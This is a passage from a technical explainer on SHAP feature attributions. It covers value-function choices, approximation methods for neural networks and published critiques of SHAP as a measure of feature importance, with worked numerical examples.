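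A SHAP value also doesn't predict how much the output changes when someone changes the feature. Changing x₁ from 1 to 0 lowers the product by 1, while the SHAP value of x₁ is 3/8. Even in the four-point model, the same change lowers the score by 1/2, twice the SHAP value, because SHAP compares x₁ = 1 with the average over both values of x₁.

### What to do with an absent feature

The Shapley axioms determine how to divide a game's payoff once the game is specified. Specifying a game for a model means choosing a value function v(S), which gives the payoff when only the features in S are known. Most networks cannot run with part of their input missing, so other values have to replace the missing features.

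The interventional version keeps the known features and draws the others from the background data, whether or not they fit together:

v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest) over background inputs X

The conditional version averages only over inputs that agree with x on the known features:

v(S) = average of f(X) over inputs X with X_S = x_S

The baseline version takes the missing values from a single reference input x′:

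v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest)

In the four-point data the two features are independent, so the interventional and conditional versions agree. They separate when features are correlated, and most clearly when one feature is a copy of another. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the model f = x₁ with data in which x₂ always equals x₁. The inputs (0,0) and (1,1) each occur half the time. At (1,1):

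| Version | Neither known | x₁ known | x₂ known | Both known | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Baseline (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The conditional version gives half the credit to x₂, a feature that the model ignores. This does not violate the dummy axiom, which applies to the game v and not to the model f. In the conditional game, x₂ is not a dummy, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁ and raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1.

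Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version, then simplified the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which gives the interventional version. According to *Explaining by Removing*, the SHAP software uses the interventional version by default. Researchers have not settled on either version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial.

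### The case for interventional values

Janzing and colleagues argue that Lundberg and Lee's simplification is itself the right definition. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the numbers a program receives as inputs. The real features behind x₁ and x₂ may share a cause, but the inputs are the only causes of the program's output, and a user can set one without changing the others. To measure the effect of x₁ = 1 on the output, we should therefore set x₁ to 1 and let the other inputs vary as they usually do. Conditioning on x₁ = 1 would also shift x₂ and mix the effects of the two inputs.

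Sundararajan and Najmi add that conditional values can mislead an auditor checking a model for fairness. If a lender has removed a protected feature from a model, that feature may still have a nonzero conditional value, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses it. In their test, a linear model of diabetes progression used only three of its ten features, but the other seven all had nonzero conditional values.

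The conditional version can even reverse the direction of an effect. In another of their examples, the model is f = 100x₁ + x₂, and the inputs (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) are equally likely. Raising x₂ always raises the output, but x₂'s conditional value is about 16 at (1,0) and about −8 at (1,1). In this data, x₂ = 0 guarantees that x₁ = 1, and x₁ affects the output much more than x₂ does, so learning that x₂ = 0 raises the expected output.

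The conditional distribution also has to be estimated from data. If every value in a dataset occurs only once, any single feature's value identifies the whole row. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, and after averaging over orders, all the features get the same value, whatever the model does. Averaging over similar rows avoids this, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the results depended on how similar the rows had to be.

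The main objection to interventional values is that they depend on inputs that never occur. Sheh's example is a model that uses age and height. To explain a prediction about a one-year-old, SHAP also evaluates the model on one-year-olds who are six feet tall, and the output is likely to be arbitrary because the training data contained none.

When x₂ is a copy of x₁, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ give the same output on every input that occurs, so no test on real data could tell them apart. Their interventional SHAP values still differ, because these are computed partly on inputs where x₁ and x₂ are not equal. The values for x₁ and x₂ are 1/2 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 1/2 for the second. Whether distinguishing the models is a strength depends on whether we want to explain the formula or its behaviour on real inputs.

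### The case for conditional values

Aas and colleagues want v(S) to represent the output we would expect from the model if we knew only the features in S. The conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. If knowing x₂ is enough to determine the output, a good guess should use that fact. *Explaining by Removing* connects this version with information theory. When a model outputs correct probabilities, averaging them over the missing features, conditional on the known ones, gives the correct probability of the label given the known features. The SHAP values then describe what we learn about the label from each feature, at least according to the model's probabilities.

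The choice can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a tree-based model to predict mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, many of them strongly correlated, and sorted the features into 12 groups. For one customer, one group was the largest reason for a higher risk of default according to their estimate of the conditional values, but the largest reason for a lower risk according to the usual SHAP calculation. The true conditional values are unknown, so part of the disagreement may come from estimation error.

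Both sides also ran simulations, but these test only how well a program computes a given definition, so they cannot settle which definition to prefer. Janzing and colleagues scored each version on linear models by its distance from the weight times the feature's deviation from its average, which is the interventional value itself. Aas and colleagues scored theirs by its distance from the true conditional values.

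Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version depends on what the explanation is for. They trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by each version of SHAP value, and set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in such a model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in log-odds from setting that feature to its average. It does show that interventional values are useful for predicting how this model responds when someone changes one input and leaves the rest alone, though a real applicant who pays off a debt will usually change several inputs at once.

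Their other experiment favoured the conditional version. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional value, because conditional values gave some credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. This is useful to a biologist looking for genes to test, who cares about the disease rather than one fitted model. However, interventional values also did better when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features. So choosing a better model can provide some of the benefit without changing the value function.

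They also saw a use for the property that worries Sundararajan and Najmi. They predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. When they included body mass index as a player, it still received conditional credit, and the other features received less. In the same way, credit for an excluded sensitive feature could reveal that a model relies on substitutes for it. An auditor can interpret either version correctly by knowing which one produced the values, since nonzero conditional credit is evidence that the output carries information about the feature, but only interventional credit is evidence that the model uses it as an input.

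### Fixing a baseline

Sundararajan and Najmi recommend the baseline version, which explains the difference between the model's output for the given input and its output for x′. The attributions depend heavily on x′. In the four-point model, using (0,0) as the baseline gives each feature 1/2, which together account for the rise in output from −1/4 to 3/4. Using (1,0) instead gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1/2.

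The dependence on the baseline can be useful. If a rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, the baseline can match the applicant on age and other features the applicant cannot change, so that those features get no credit. When no single baseline is an obvious choice, averaging the SHAP values over many baselines from the background data gives the interventional values again.

The baseline version also has a uniqueness theorem in which the axioms apply to the model f. Besides linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, the theorem requires that changing a feature's units makes no difference, and that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its credit. Replacing this last requirement with a different one leads to integrated gradients. This method moves all the features from the baseline to the input together and adds up the gradients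 along the way. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5,1) with a baseline of zero, the baseline Shapley values are 170 and 46, while integrated gradients give 180 and 36. Axioms about the model therefore still leave a choice of method, and they don't determine the baseline.

*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) applies the baseline version to FinBERT, a language model that scores the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. A sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter scored 0.94, and a neutral baseline sentence about a financial statement for the year scored −0.04. The method attributed 0.95 of the 0.98 difference to "strong", 0.05 to "earnings" and −0.02 to "for this quarter". FinBERT also has to score mixtures of the two sentences, such as one about a "strong financial statement", so a fixed baseline does not remove the problem of unnatural inputs.

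### Bringing in causes outside the model

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a value function that, unlike these versions, describes what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world and other features responded. It sets the known features and lets the features they cause change in response. In the copied-feature example, the Shapley values at (1,1) then depend on which feature causes the other. If x₁ causes x₂, they are 1/2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If x₂ causes x₁, both are 1/4, because changing x₂ changes the output through x₁.

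*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) instead drops the symmetry axiom, arguing that the four usual axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models. It averages only over feature orderings in which causes come before their effects. If x₂ were the cause of x₁, then with the conditional value function x₂ would get the full 1/2 and x₁ would get nothing, even though the model uses only x₁.

Both proposals require causal knowledge that the model and its data do not provide. They also make the terminology less consistent. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for a baseline that follows the causal structure of the data, whereas Janzing and colleagues invoke intervention to justify ignoring that structure. Interventional values reported in two papers may therefore be different quantities.

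## How are SHAP values computed for a deep network?

SHAP values for a deep network are nearly always estimates, because the exact formula requires an output for every subset of the features. M features have 2^M subsets, which is over a million for 20 features and over 10¹⁸ for 60. Each subset's output is also an average over background data, so with 20 features and 100 background inputs, one exact explanation takes about 100 million runs of the network.

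*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists fast exact algorithms for linear models, decision trees and several other kinds of model, all of which exploit the model's structure. Neural networks in general have no such structure. Computing their SHAP values is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe that no fast method works for every network. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, point out that this kind of difficulty already arises for a single sigmoid neuron with binary inputs, which is a linear model whose output is passed through an S-shaped curve. These results concern the worst case, so the computation may still be manageable for a particular network.

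### Sampling orders

The most direct way to estimate SHAP values follows their definition. A program starts with every feature absent, adds the features in a random order, and records how much each one changes the output. It repeats this with new orders and averages each feature's changes. Each order takes M + 1 evaluations of the value function and gives an estimate for every feature. *MeClear* (2026) shows, in a proof about valuing an AI agent's stored memories, that the changes along any one order telescope. The averaged estimates therefore add up to the full output minus the base value, however few orders the program samples.

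Averaging over random feature orders requires no assumptions beyond the chosen value function and adds only sampling error. The four-point model needs just one order, because each feature adds the same amount wherever it comes in the order. For the product x₁x₂, a single order misses the true SHAP value by 0.125. Averaging 100 random orders reduces the typical error to about 0.0125, and halving that takes 400 orders.

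### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP itself, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for the values φᵢ that make a simple sum match the value function as closely as possible, by minimising

Σ_S π(S) [v(S) − φ₀ − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ]²

The weights come from the Shapley kernel,

π(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|)]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets with |S| features. The kernel is infinite for the empty and the full set, so the sum has to match v exactly for both.

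The kayak example from the previous section shows that this works. With three players, the kernel gives every crew of one or two the same weight, 1/3. Alice covers 5 km alone, and the full crew loses 2 km without her, so the best fit for her considered separately is the midpoint, 3.5. The same calculation gives 2.5 for Bob and 4 for Carol. These add up to 10, but the full crew covers only 9 km, so matching that total exactly takes 1/3 off each. The results, 3⅙, 2⅙ and 3⅔, are the Shapley values. The fit finds them even though no simple sum reproduces all the distances in the kayak table, so KernelSHAP does not assume that the features act separately.

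With many features, a program fits the regression to a sample of subsets. The kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large subsets, which show the effect of an individual feature most clearly. For 20 features, a subset of one feature gets nearly 50,000 times the weight of a subset of ten. There are far more subsets of ten, but a program that samples according to the kernel still draws subsets of one about five times as often as subsets of ten.

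Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. With the same number of model runs, KernelSHAP gave more accurate estimates than sampling feature orders. LIME also fits a weighted linear model, but its designers chose the weights by rule of thumb, and its values could differ considerably from the SHAP values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, agrees that the regression can make better use of a sample, but notes that sampling feature orders gives unbiased estimates.

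Both methods can give different answers from one run to the next. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated each with five random seeds, on four datasets and five classes of model, and found similar patterns of variation. The seed affected the choice of both background data and subsets, so sampling more subsets would remove only part of the variation.

### Passing contributions back through the layers

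DeepSHAP uses the network's layers to avoid sampling subsets. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation for the input with its activation for a reference input. The ratio between a unit's change in output and its change in input is a multiplier. DeepLIFT multiplies these ratios along each path from the output back to a feature and adds up the paths, much as the chain rule does for derivatives. In DeepSHAP, the reference is the average input, and each multiplier comes from the SHAP values of one small component. The final step is

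φᵢ ≈ mᵢ (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

where mᵢ is the combined multiplier for feature i.

A network with one unit shows where the error comes from. Let

f(x) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and explain (1,1) with (0,0) as the reference. The sum inside the unit rises from −1 to 2, a change of 3, while the output rises from 0 to 2. The multiplier for the bend is therefore 2/3, and the features get 4/3 and 2/3. The exact Shapley values with this baseline are 3/2 and 1/2. DeepSHAP gives x₂ too much credit because it replaces the bend with a straight line, which hides the fact that x₂ alone cannot lift the output above zero.

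DeepSHAP handles some components exactly. A max-pooling unit passes on the largest of its inputs, and Lundberg and Lee found a fast way to compute its Shapley values. If the inputs are 5, 4 and 0 and the reference is all zeros, the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. The errors arise when DeepSHAP combines components. It assumes that the features are independent and that the network is close enough to linear for the combination to work. If the network is too nonlinear, extra computing time does not reduce the error.

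### Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP

Integrated gradients, which add up the slopes along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, also need no subsets:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

For the one-unit network, the gradient is zero until t = 1/3 and (2, 1) after that, so the features get 4/3 and 2/3, as in DeepSHAP. One backward pass gives the gradient for all the features, so the number of passes need not grow with the number of features.

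This formula is a Shapley value for a different game. Suppose we cut each feature's move from x′ᵢ to xᵢ into 1,000 small steps and treat every step as a player. If we take the steps in random order, the features nearly always advance at about the same pace, so the intermediate inputs stay close to the straight line. As the steps shrink, each feature's total credit approaches its integrated gradient. This limit is the Aumann–Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed for games with a continuum of players. Ordinary SHAP changes each feature in a single step, which is why the two methods give different answers for the one-unit network.

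GradientSHAP extends the method from one baseline to many. It repeatedly draws a background input and a random point on the line between that input and x, multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the two inputs, and averages the results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as an approximation that takes little computation. More draws reduce the sampling noise, but the average approaches the Aumann–Shapley value, not the SHAP value. Both gradient methods also assume the network has useful gradients between the baseline and the input, at points that may be unlike anything in its training data.

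### Training a network to predict SHAP values

FastSHAP, which Neil Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2022, does most of the work in advance. It trains a second network, the explainer, to take an input x and return a value φ̂ᵢ(x) for every feature. Training minimises

average over x and S of [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φ̂ᵢ(x)]²

with the subsets S drawn according to the Shapley kernel. This is KernelSHAP's regression spread over many inputs, so the explainer can learn without ever receiving a correct SHAP value. Adding the same amount to all of its outputs makes them add up to the right total. After training, a new explanation takes one pass through the explainer.

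FastSHAP assumes that new inputs resemble its training inputs. Its errors come from whatever the explainer failed to learn, and the output doesn't show how large they are for a particular input. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) tested a trained predictor of this kind on text classifiers. The predictor's explanations were more faithful than those of KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but less faithful than those of slower methods. It also learned well from only a tenth of the training data.

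Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, adapted FastSHAP to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They trained the explainer on stored KernelSHAP estimates because each new evaluation of v requires a full run of a large model. The explainer took 0.13 seconds per explanation, compared with 23.4 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 subsets, and a summary score based on its values had a correlation of 0.99 with KernelSHAP's. This comparison somewhat overstates the explainer's advantage, because KernelSHAP with only 200 subsets took 3.3 seconds and agreed slightly better with the 1,500-subset result than the explainer did. The explainer's values for individual tokens could also differ from KernelSHAP's even when the summary scores match closely.

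### Exact values and guaranteed bounds

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes upper and lower limits guaranteed to contain the true SHAP value. To explain feature i, the algorithm starts with all subsets of the other features in one group. It passes ranges of numbers through the network's layers to limit how much adding i could change the output for any subset in the group. It then splits the group into subsets that contain some other feature j and those that don't, and repeats the calculation for each half. The limits tighten as the groups get smaller, and if they meet, as they do immediately for a linear model, the value is exact.

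These are median times on a single GPU, with 100 background inputs and a time limit of 600 seconds. "Within 10%" means that the true value differs from the midpoint of the range by at most 10% of the network's output.

| Dataset | Features | Hidden layers | Within 10% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20 | one of 8 units | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | one of 8 units | 17 s | 25 s |
| Default | 23 | three of 64 units | 127 s | 133 s |
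| Auto | 25 | two of 32 units | 81 s | 316 s |
| BreastCancer | 30 | two of 32 units | 49 s | not reached |
| Annealing | 38 | two of 32 units | 269 s | not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | two of 32 units | 13 s | not reached |

Listing all the subsets was faster for 20 features, at 9 seconds, but ran out of memory for anything larger. The table leaves out three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, on which the new algorithm could not produce tight limits.

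Computation time depends less on the number of units than on the shape of the function the network has learned. On the Mushroom data, the algorithm found exact values for networks with up to 32,768 units in one hidden layer, and the time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. Replacing the bends in the eight-unit network with smooth tanh curves raised the time from 25 to 670 seconds. The algorithm also handled a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, with the image divided into 64 squares. There are more than 10¹⁹ subsets of 64 squares, but the output stayed constant across so many of them that computing the exact values took only 34 seconds. All of these networks are tiny by current standards.

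Exact values can also be used to check the estimates. Boetius and colleagues found that LeverageSHAP, a 2025 refinement of KernelSHAP's sampling, was more accurate than KernelSHAP. TreeMSR, another 2025 method, did well on some datasets and badly on others.

Marzouk and colleagues instead looked for types of network whose structure makes exact computation feasible. A tensor train is a kind of tensor network that stores a huge table of outputs as a single chain of small arrays. They proved that SHAP values for tensor trains take a manageable amount of time to compute, and very little if many processors work in parallel. They then converted binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, into tensor trains. Computing SHAP values for these networks is hard even with one hidden layer, but becomes manageable at any depth if the layers are narrow. Even then it may take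 too long in practice, because the bound on the running time contains the factor R^W, where W is the width and R is the largest threshold at which a unit switches on. With R = 10 and a width of 20, that factor is 10²⁰.

### Choosing and masking features in images and text

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and a photograph can have millions, so explanations of images usually treat patches or larger regions as the features. In text, the features can be tokens, words, phrases or whole sentences. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) examines how adjectives affect language models, treating 100 adjectives as the features and estimating their Shapley values with KernelSHAP.

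Grouping features shortens the calculation, but it can also change how much credit they receive in total. If Alice and Bob always board the kayak together, they count as one player with a Shapley value of 5 km, whereas their separate values add up to 5⅓ km. Similarly, a patch's value need not equal the sum of its pixels' values.

The program also has to fill the gap when a feature is absent. LIME replaces a missing image region with the average of the neighbouring pixels. In a transformer, a program can instead block attention to a token, so that the rest of the network cannot use it. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compared six methods on 100 questions for the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B. They masked the whole image and measured how far the model's answer probabilities were from those it gave with no image at all:

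| Treatment of the masked image | Distance from the answer without an image |
|---|---|
| Block attention to it | 0.37 |
| Replace its tokens with average ones | 1.38 |
| Replace its tokens with padding | 1.45 |
| Make it black | 2.72 |
| Blur it | 3.14 |
| Make it grey | 3.27 |

A black rectangle is still an image, and the model evidently responds to it as one. Blocking attention came much closer to removing the image but did not remove it completely.

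Yang found that word rankings became less stable as texts grew longer. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared integrated gradients with KernelSHAP on DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging" and changed little between runs. KernelSHAP also highlighted relevant words, but its scores were noisier and shifted with the background data and the input format. This is weak evidence about which method is more faithful, because Kancharla judged the explanations by eye and had to reshape the inputs to run KernelSHAP. Integrated gradients involve no random sampling, so they would be expected to change little between runs whether or not they are accurate.

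### Does an answer come from the question or the image?

A vision-language model may answer that a banana is yellow because bananas usually are, even when the picture shows a different colour. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues used SHAP values to measure this tendency. The players are the tokens of the question and blocks of the image. The payoff is

v(S) = D(p_text, p_∅) − D(p_text, p_S)

where p_text gives the model's answer probabilities without the image, p_S gives them when only the players in S are present, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A player with a positive value pulls the answer towards what the model would have said without looking.

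They combine the values into a single score for each answer:

score = φ̄_question − [ln(1 + exp(−φ̄_image)) − ln 2]

Here φ̄_question and φ̄_image are the average SHAP values of the question tokens and the image blocks. The bracketed term is zero when the image has no net effect on the answer, and it grows as the image moves the answer away from the text-only answer. A high score therefore means the model relied on the question.

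They tested nine models on 842 statements about pictures that contradict common sense. Accuracy was 96 per cent for the tenth of answers with the lowest scores and 15 per cent for the tenth with the highest. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen right one 83.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure was only about 64 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B on two sets of more ordinary questions.

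The strong result is partly due to the design. The text-only answer is usually wrong in this benchmark, so a model can usually be right only by moving away from it, and the SHAP values add up to a measure of that movement. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the method divides the credit correctly between question and image. The average score ranged from −0.33 to −0.61 across the six masking methods, but all six ranked the answers in much the same order.

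However, the scores helped improve the models. Adding the score to the training loss raised accuracy on the benchmark by an average of 4.5 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, with gains for seven of eight models. The training score used only two players, the whole question and the whole image, so computing exact Shapley values required only four subsets. In another experiment, a search for instructions that lowered the score corrected 113 of the 374 answers that Qwen3-VL-8B had got wrong. That count doesn't include any right answers that the search might have made wrong.

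### Scores for groups of features

However accurately a program computes them, SHAP values at (1,1) cannot distinguish the product x₁x₂ from the sum −1/2 + 3x₁/4 + 3x₂/4. An interaction score can, because it measures what two features add together beyond what each adds alone:

v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

This is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 1/4 for the product and 1 − 5/8 − 5/8 + 1/4 = 0 for the sum.

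A 256-word text has 32,640 pairs of words and far more groups of three or four, so computing every interaction is impractical. *SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few interactions matter. It uses a Fourier transform to write v as a sum of terms, one for each group of features, and looks for the large terms without calculating all the others. Shapley values and several kinds of interaction score can then be computed from the same terms. The method will miss effects that are spread thinly over many groups.

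The assumption seems to hold in at least some cases. *ProxySPEX* (2025), the successor to SPEX, reports that about 200 terms often reproduced a model's behaviour nearly as well as a much larger set, both in sentiment classification of texts with 256 to 512 features and in image captioning. Such an explanation is no longer than a list of single-feature scores for the same text, and it also shows which words acted together.

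## When do SHAP values mislead?

SHAP values mislead people who use them to judge which features determined a decision or what would happen if a feature changed, because they measure neither. The uniqueness theorem behind Shapley values does not show that the values match what people mean by importance, although Deng and colleagues regard the theorem as strong support for the values' faithfulness.

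### Impossible inputs and redundant features

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that interventional and conditional values both have problems. Interventional values depend partly on impossible inputs, such as Sheh's six-foot one-year-olds. They point out that such inputs are almost unavoidable when one feature is calculated from others. For example, if x₃ is always the product of x₁ and x₂, SHAP might still run the model on (2, 3, −1). Someone can also deliberately build a model that gives misleading SHAP values.

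Conditional values avoid impossible inputs, but they depend on which features the analyst includes in the calculation. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of a feature. For the product x₁x₂ on the four-point data, each feature has a SHAP value of 3/8 at (1,1). Adding a feature x₃ that always equals x₂ leaves the output the same for every input that occurs, but the conditional values become 5/12 for x₁ and 1/6 each for x₂ and x₃. The value of x₁ rises because x₁ adds more to the output once x₂ or its copy is known, and at least one of them now comes before x₁ in two thirds of the orders instead of half. Two auditors will therefore report different values for x₁ if only one of them includes the copy.

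Asymmetric Shapley values, which average over only the orders in which causes come before effects, solve only part of this problem. If the copy x₃ is an effect of x₂, it gets no credit, but x₁ still gets 5/12. The problem doesn't arise in the linear four-point model, where x₁ keeps its 1/4 and x₂ and x₃ share the other 1/4.

### Contributions and importance

Kumar and colleagues accept that SHAP values make sense for a linear model with independent features, but find them much less informative when features multiply. Suppose the model is x₁x₂, with independent features that average zero. The expected output stays at zero until both features are known, so SHAP always splits the output equally between them. When x₁ is 10 and x₂ is 0.3, the output is 3 and each feature gets 1.5. But raising x₂ by 1 raises the output by 10, while raising x₁ by 1 raises it by only 0.3.

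The equal split is a defensible division of credit, because setting either feature to its average of zero would make the output zero. But it doesn't measure how sensitive the output is to each feature.

Kumar and colleagues also compare SHAP with how people explain things to each other. People usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP explains why the output differs from the average, which may not be the output for any real case. For example, the product x₁x₂ is always 0 or 1 on the four-point data, so nobody would expect its average of 1/4.

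People also prefer explanations that cite necessary causes. In an example that Kumar and colleagues take from the philosophy of explanation, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, people would cite the temperature, since neither mutation was necessary. With a baseline in which all three causes are absent, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. SHAP therefore ranks the temperature first, as people would, but it also assigns positive values to the mutations, which people would leave out.

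These objections do not rule out using SHAP. An analyst can choose a more natural comparison than the average. Kumar and colleagues accept SHAP in narrow settings where its values have a clear interpretation, but they argue against treating it as a general measure of importance.

### Irrelevant features with large SHAP values

Huang and Marques-Silva showed in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that an exact SHAP value can be zero for a feature that matters to a prediction, and non-zero for one that does not. Better sampling cannot fix this, because the values are already exact.

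In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang illustrate the problem with an imaginary college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The classifier uses three features: whether the student is in the honours programme, whether they come from an urban household, and whether their field is humanities, arts or sciences.

| Student | Predicted activities |
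|---|---|
| Honours | 1 |
| Not honours, humanities or sciences | 0 |
| Not honours, arts, non-urban household | 4 |
| Not honours, arts, urban household | 7 |

The prediction to explain is the 1 for an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences. If all twelve combinations of features are equally likely, the payoffs are:

| What is known | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17/12 |
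| Urban household | 5/3 |
| Sciences | 1/2 |
| Urban household and sciences | 1/2 |
| Honours, with or without the others | 1 |

The classifier predicts 1 for every honours student, so nothing else about this student affects the prediction. Yet the SHAP values are 0 for honours, 1/12 for the urban household and −1/2 for sciences.

Learning that the student is an honours student lowers the expected prediction from 17/12 or 5/3 to 1 in some feature orders and raises it from 1/2 to 1 in others. These changes happen to cancel in the weighted average, so the SHAP value is zero.

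Huang and Marques-Silva define relevance through logic instead of averages. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is an abductive explanation if no proper subset of it is sufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. For this student, the only abductive explanation is honours status, so the other two features are irrelevant. Every minimal set of features whose change can alter the prediction also consists only of relevant features.

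A student's SHAP values can also change when the model still treats similar students the same way. If the predictions of 4 and 7 become 2 and 3, the classifier still predicts 1 for every honours student, but the same student's SHAP values become about 0.28 for honours, 0.03 for the urban household and −0.22 for sciences. Honours status moves from last place to first because the predictions changed for arts students outside the honours programme.

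*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) reports how often such conflicts occur among all 65,536 functions that turn four yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no output. The table counts a function if the conflict occurs for at least one of its 16 inputs, and compares SHAP values by absolute value.

| Conflict | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.7% |
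| An irrelevant feature has a larger value than a relevant one | 61.7% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.9% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value | 1.9% |

The conflicts are rarer when we count individual inputs. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at most 10 per cent of inputs, and ranks first for fewer than one in 600.

SHAP can mislead in the same way when the output is a genuine quantity, not just when class labels are treated as quantities, as in the college example. Marques-Silva gives a model with two yes-or-no features that outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 1 − 6α if x₂ = 0 and 1 + 2α if x₂ = 1. At (1,1), the SHAP value of x₁ is 0 and that of x₂ is α, which can be any number other than zero. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the result to models in which a small change in the input can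 cause only a limited change in the output.

### Corrected scores, and the case for the original ones

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep the Shapley formula and blame the value function. They propose several replacements, which begin by asking only whether a prediction is the same as the one being explained. One of them is

v(S) = the share of inputs agreeing with x on S that get the same prediction as x

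For the college student, this value function gives honours status a score of 1/2 and the other features 0. Létoffé and colleagues added it to the SHAP software and compared the new version with the ordinary one on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. The ordinary version ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the new version never did. However, the new value function does not guarantee that irrelevant features get 0, and it makes no substantive difference when the classifier has only two classes.

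Another of their value functions gives that guarantee:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

With this rule, a feature's value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The college student's honours status gets a value of 1. However, values under this rule can be much harder to compute than ordinary SHAP values. For some classifiers written as logical circuits, a fast algorithm computes ordinary SHAP values exactly, but computing the values under this rule is NP-hard.

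*The Explanation Game* (2025) describes nuSHAP, a tool that makes the calculation practical by checking sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. The result then depends on the sample, and nuSHAP can fail in the same way as conditional values. If every value in the sample occurs only once, every feature looks sufficient by itself and all features get equal credit.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) compares nuSHAP with SHAP on the same sampled inputs from ten tabular datasets and MNIST. It measures how far the two tools agree on the top five features, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the highest places the most weight. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on the iris data to 0 on MNIST, although the iris data has only four features to rank. The paper's conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is therefore too strong.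 The comparison also cannot show which tool is better, because they compute different quantities.

The best defence of ordinary SHAP values is that they describe how the features moved the score, while relevance concerns which features were enough to guarantee the decision. Both are useful in the four-point model. At (0,1) the score is 1/4, which is below the threshold of one half, so the decision is 0. Fixing x₁ = 0 guarantees that decision, so x₂ is irrelevant to it. The SHAP values are −1/4 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂. It would be odd to call the value for x₂ a mistake, since the score would have been −1/4 if x₂ had been 0. Explaining the score therefore requires both features, even though x₁ alone explains the decision.

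This defence explains why nearly every function in the table gives some irrelevant feature a non-zero value, but it does not justify the common practice of treating a value near zero as proof that a feature had no effect. Marques-Silva agrees that nothing is wrong with the theory of Shapley values, so the dispute is about which value function should count as a measure of importance.

### Predicting what happens when a feature changes

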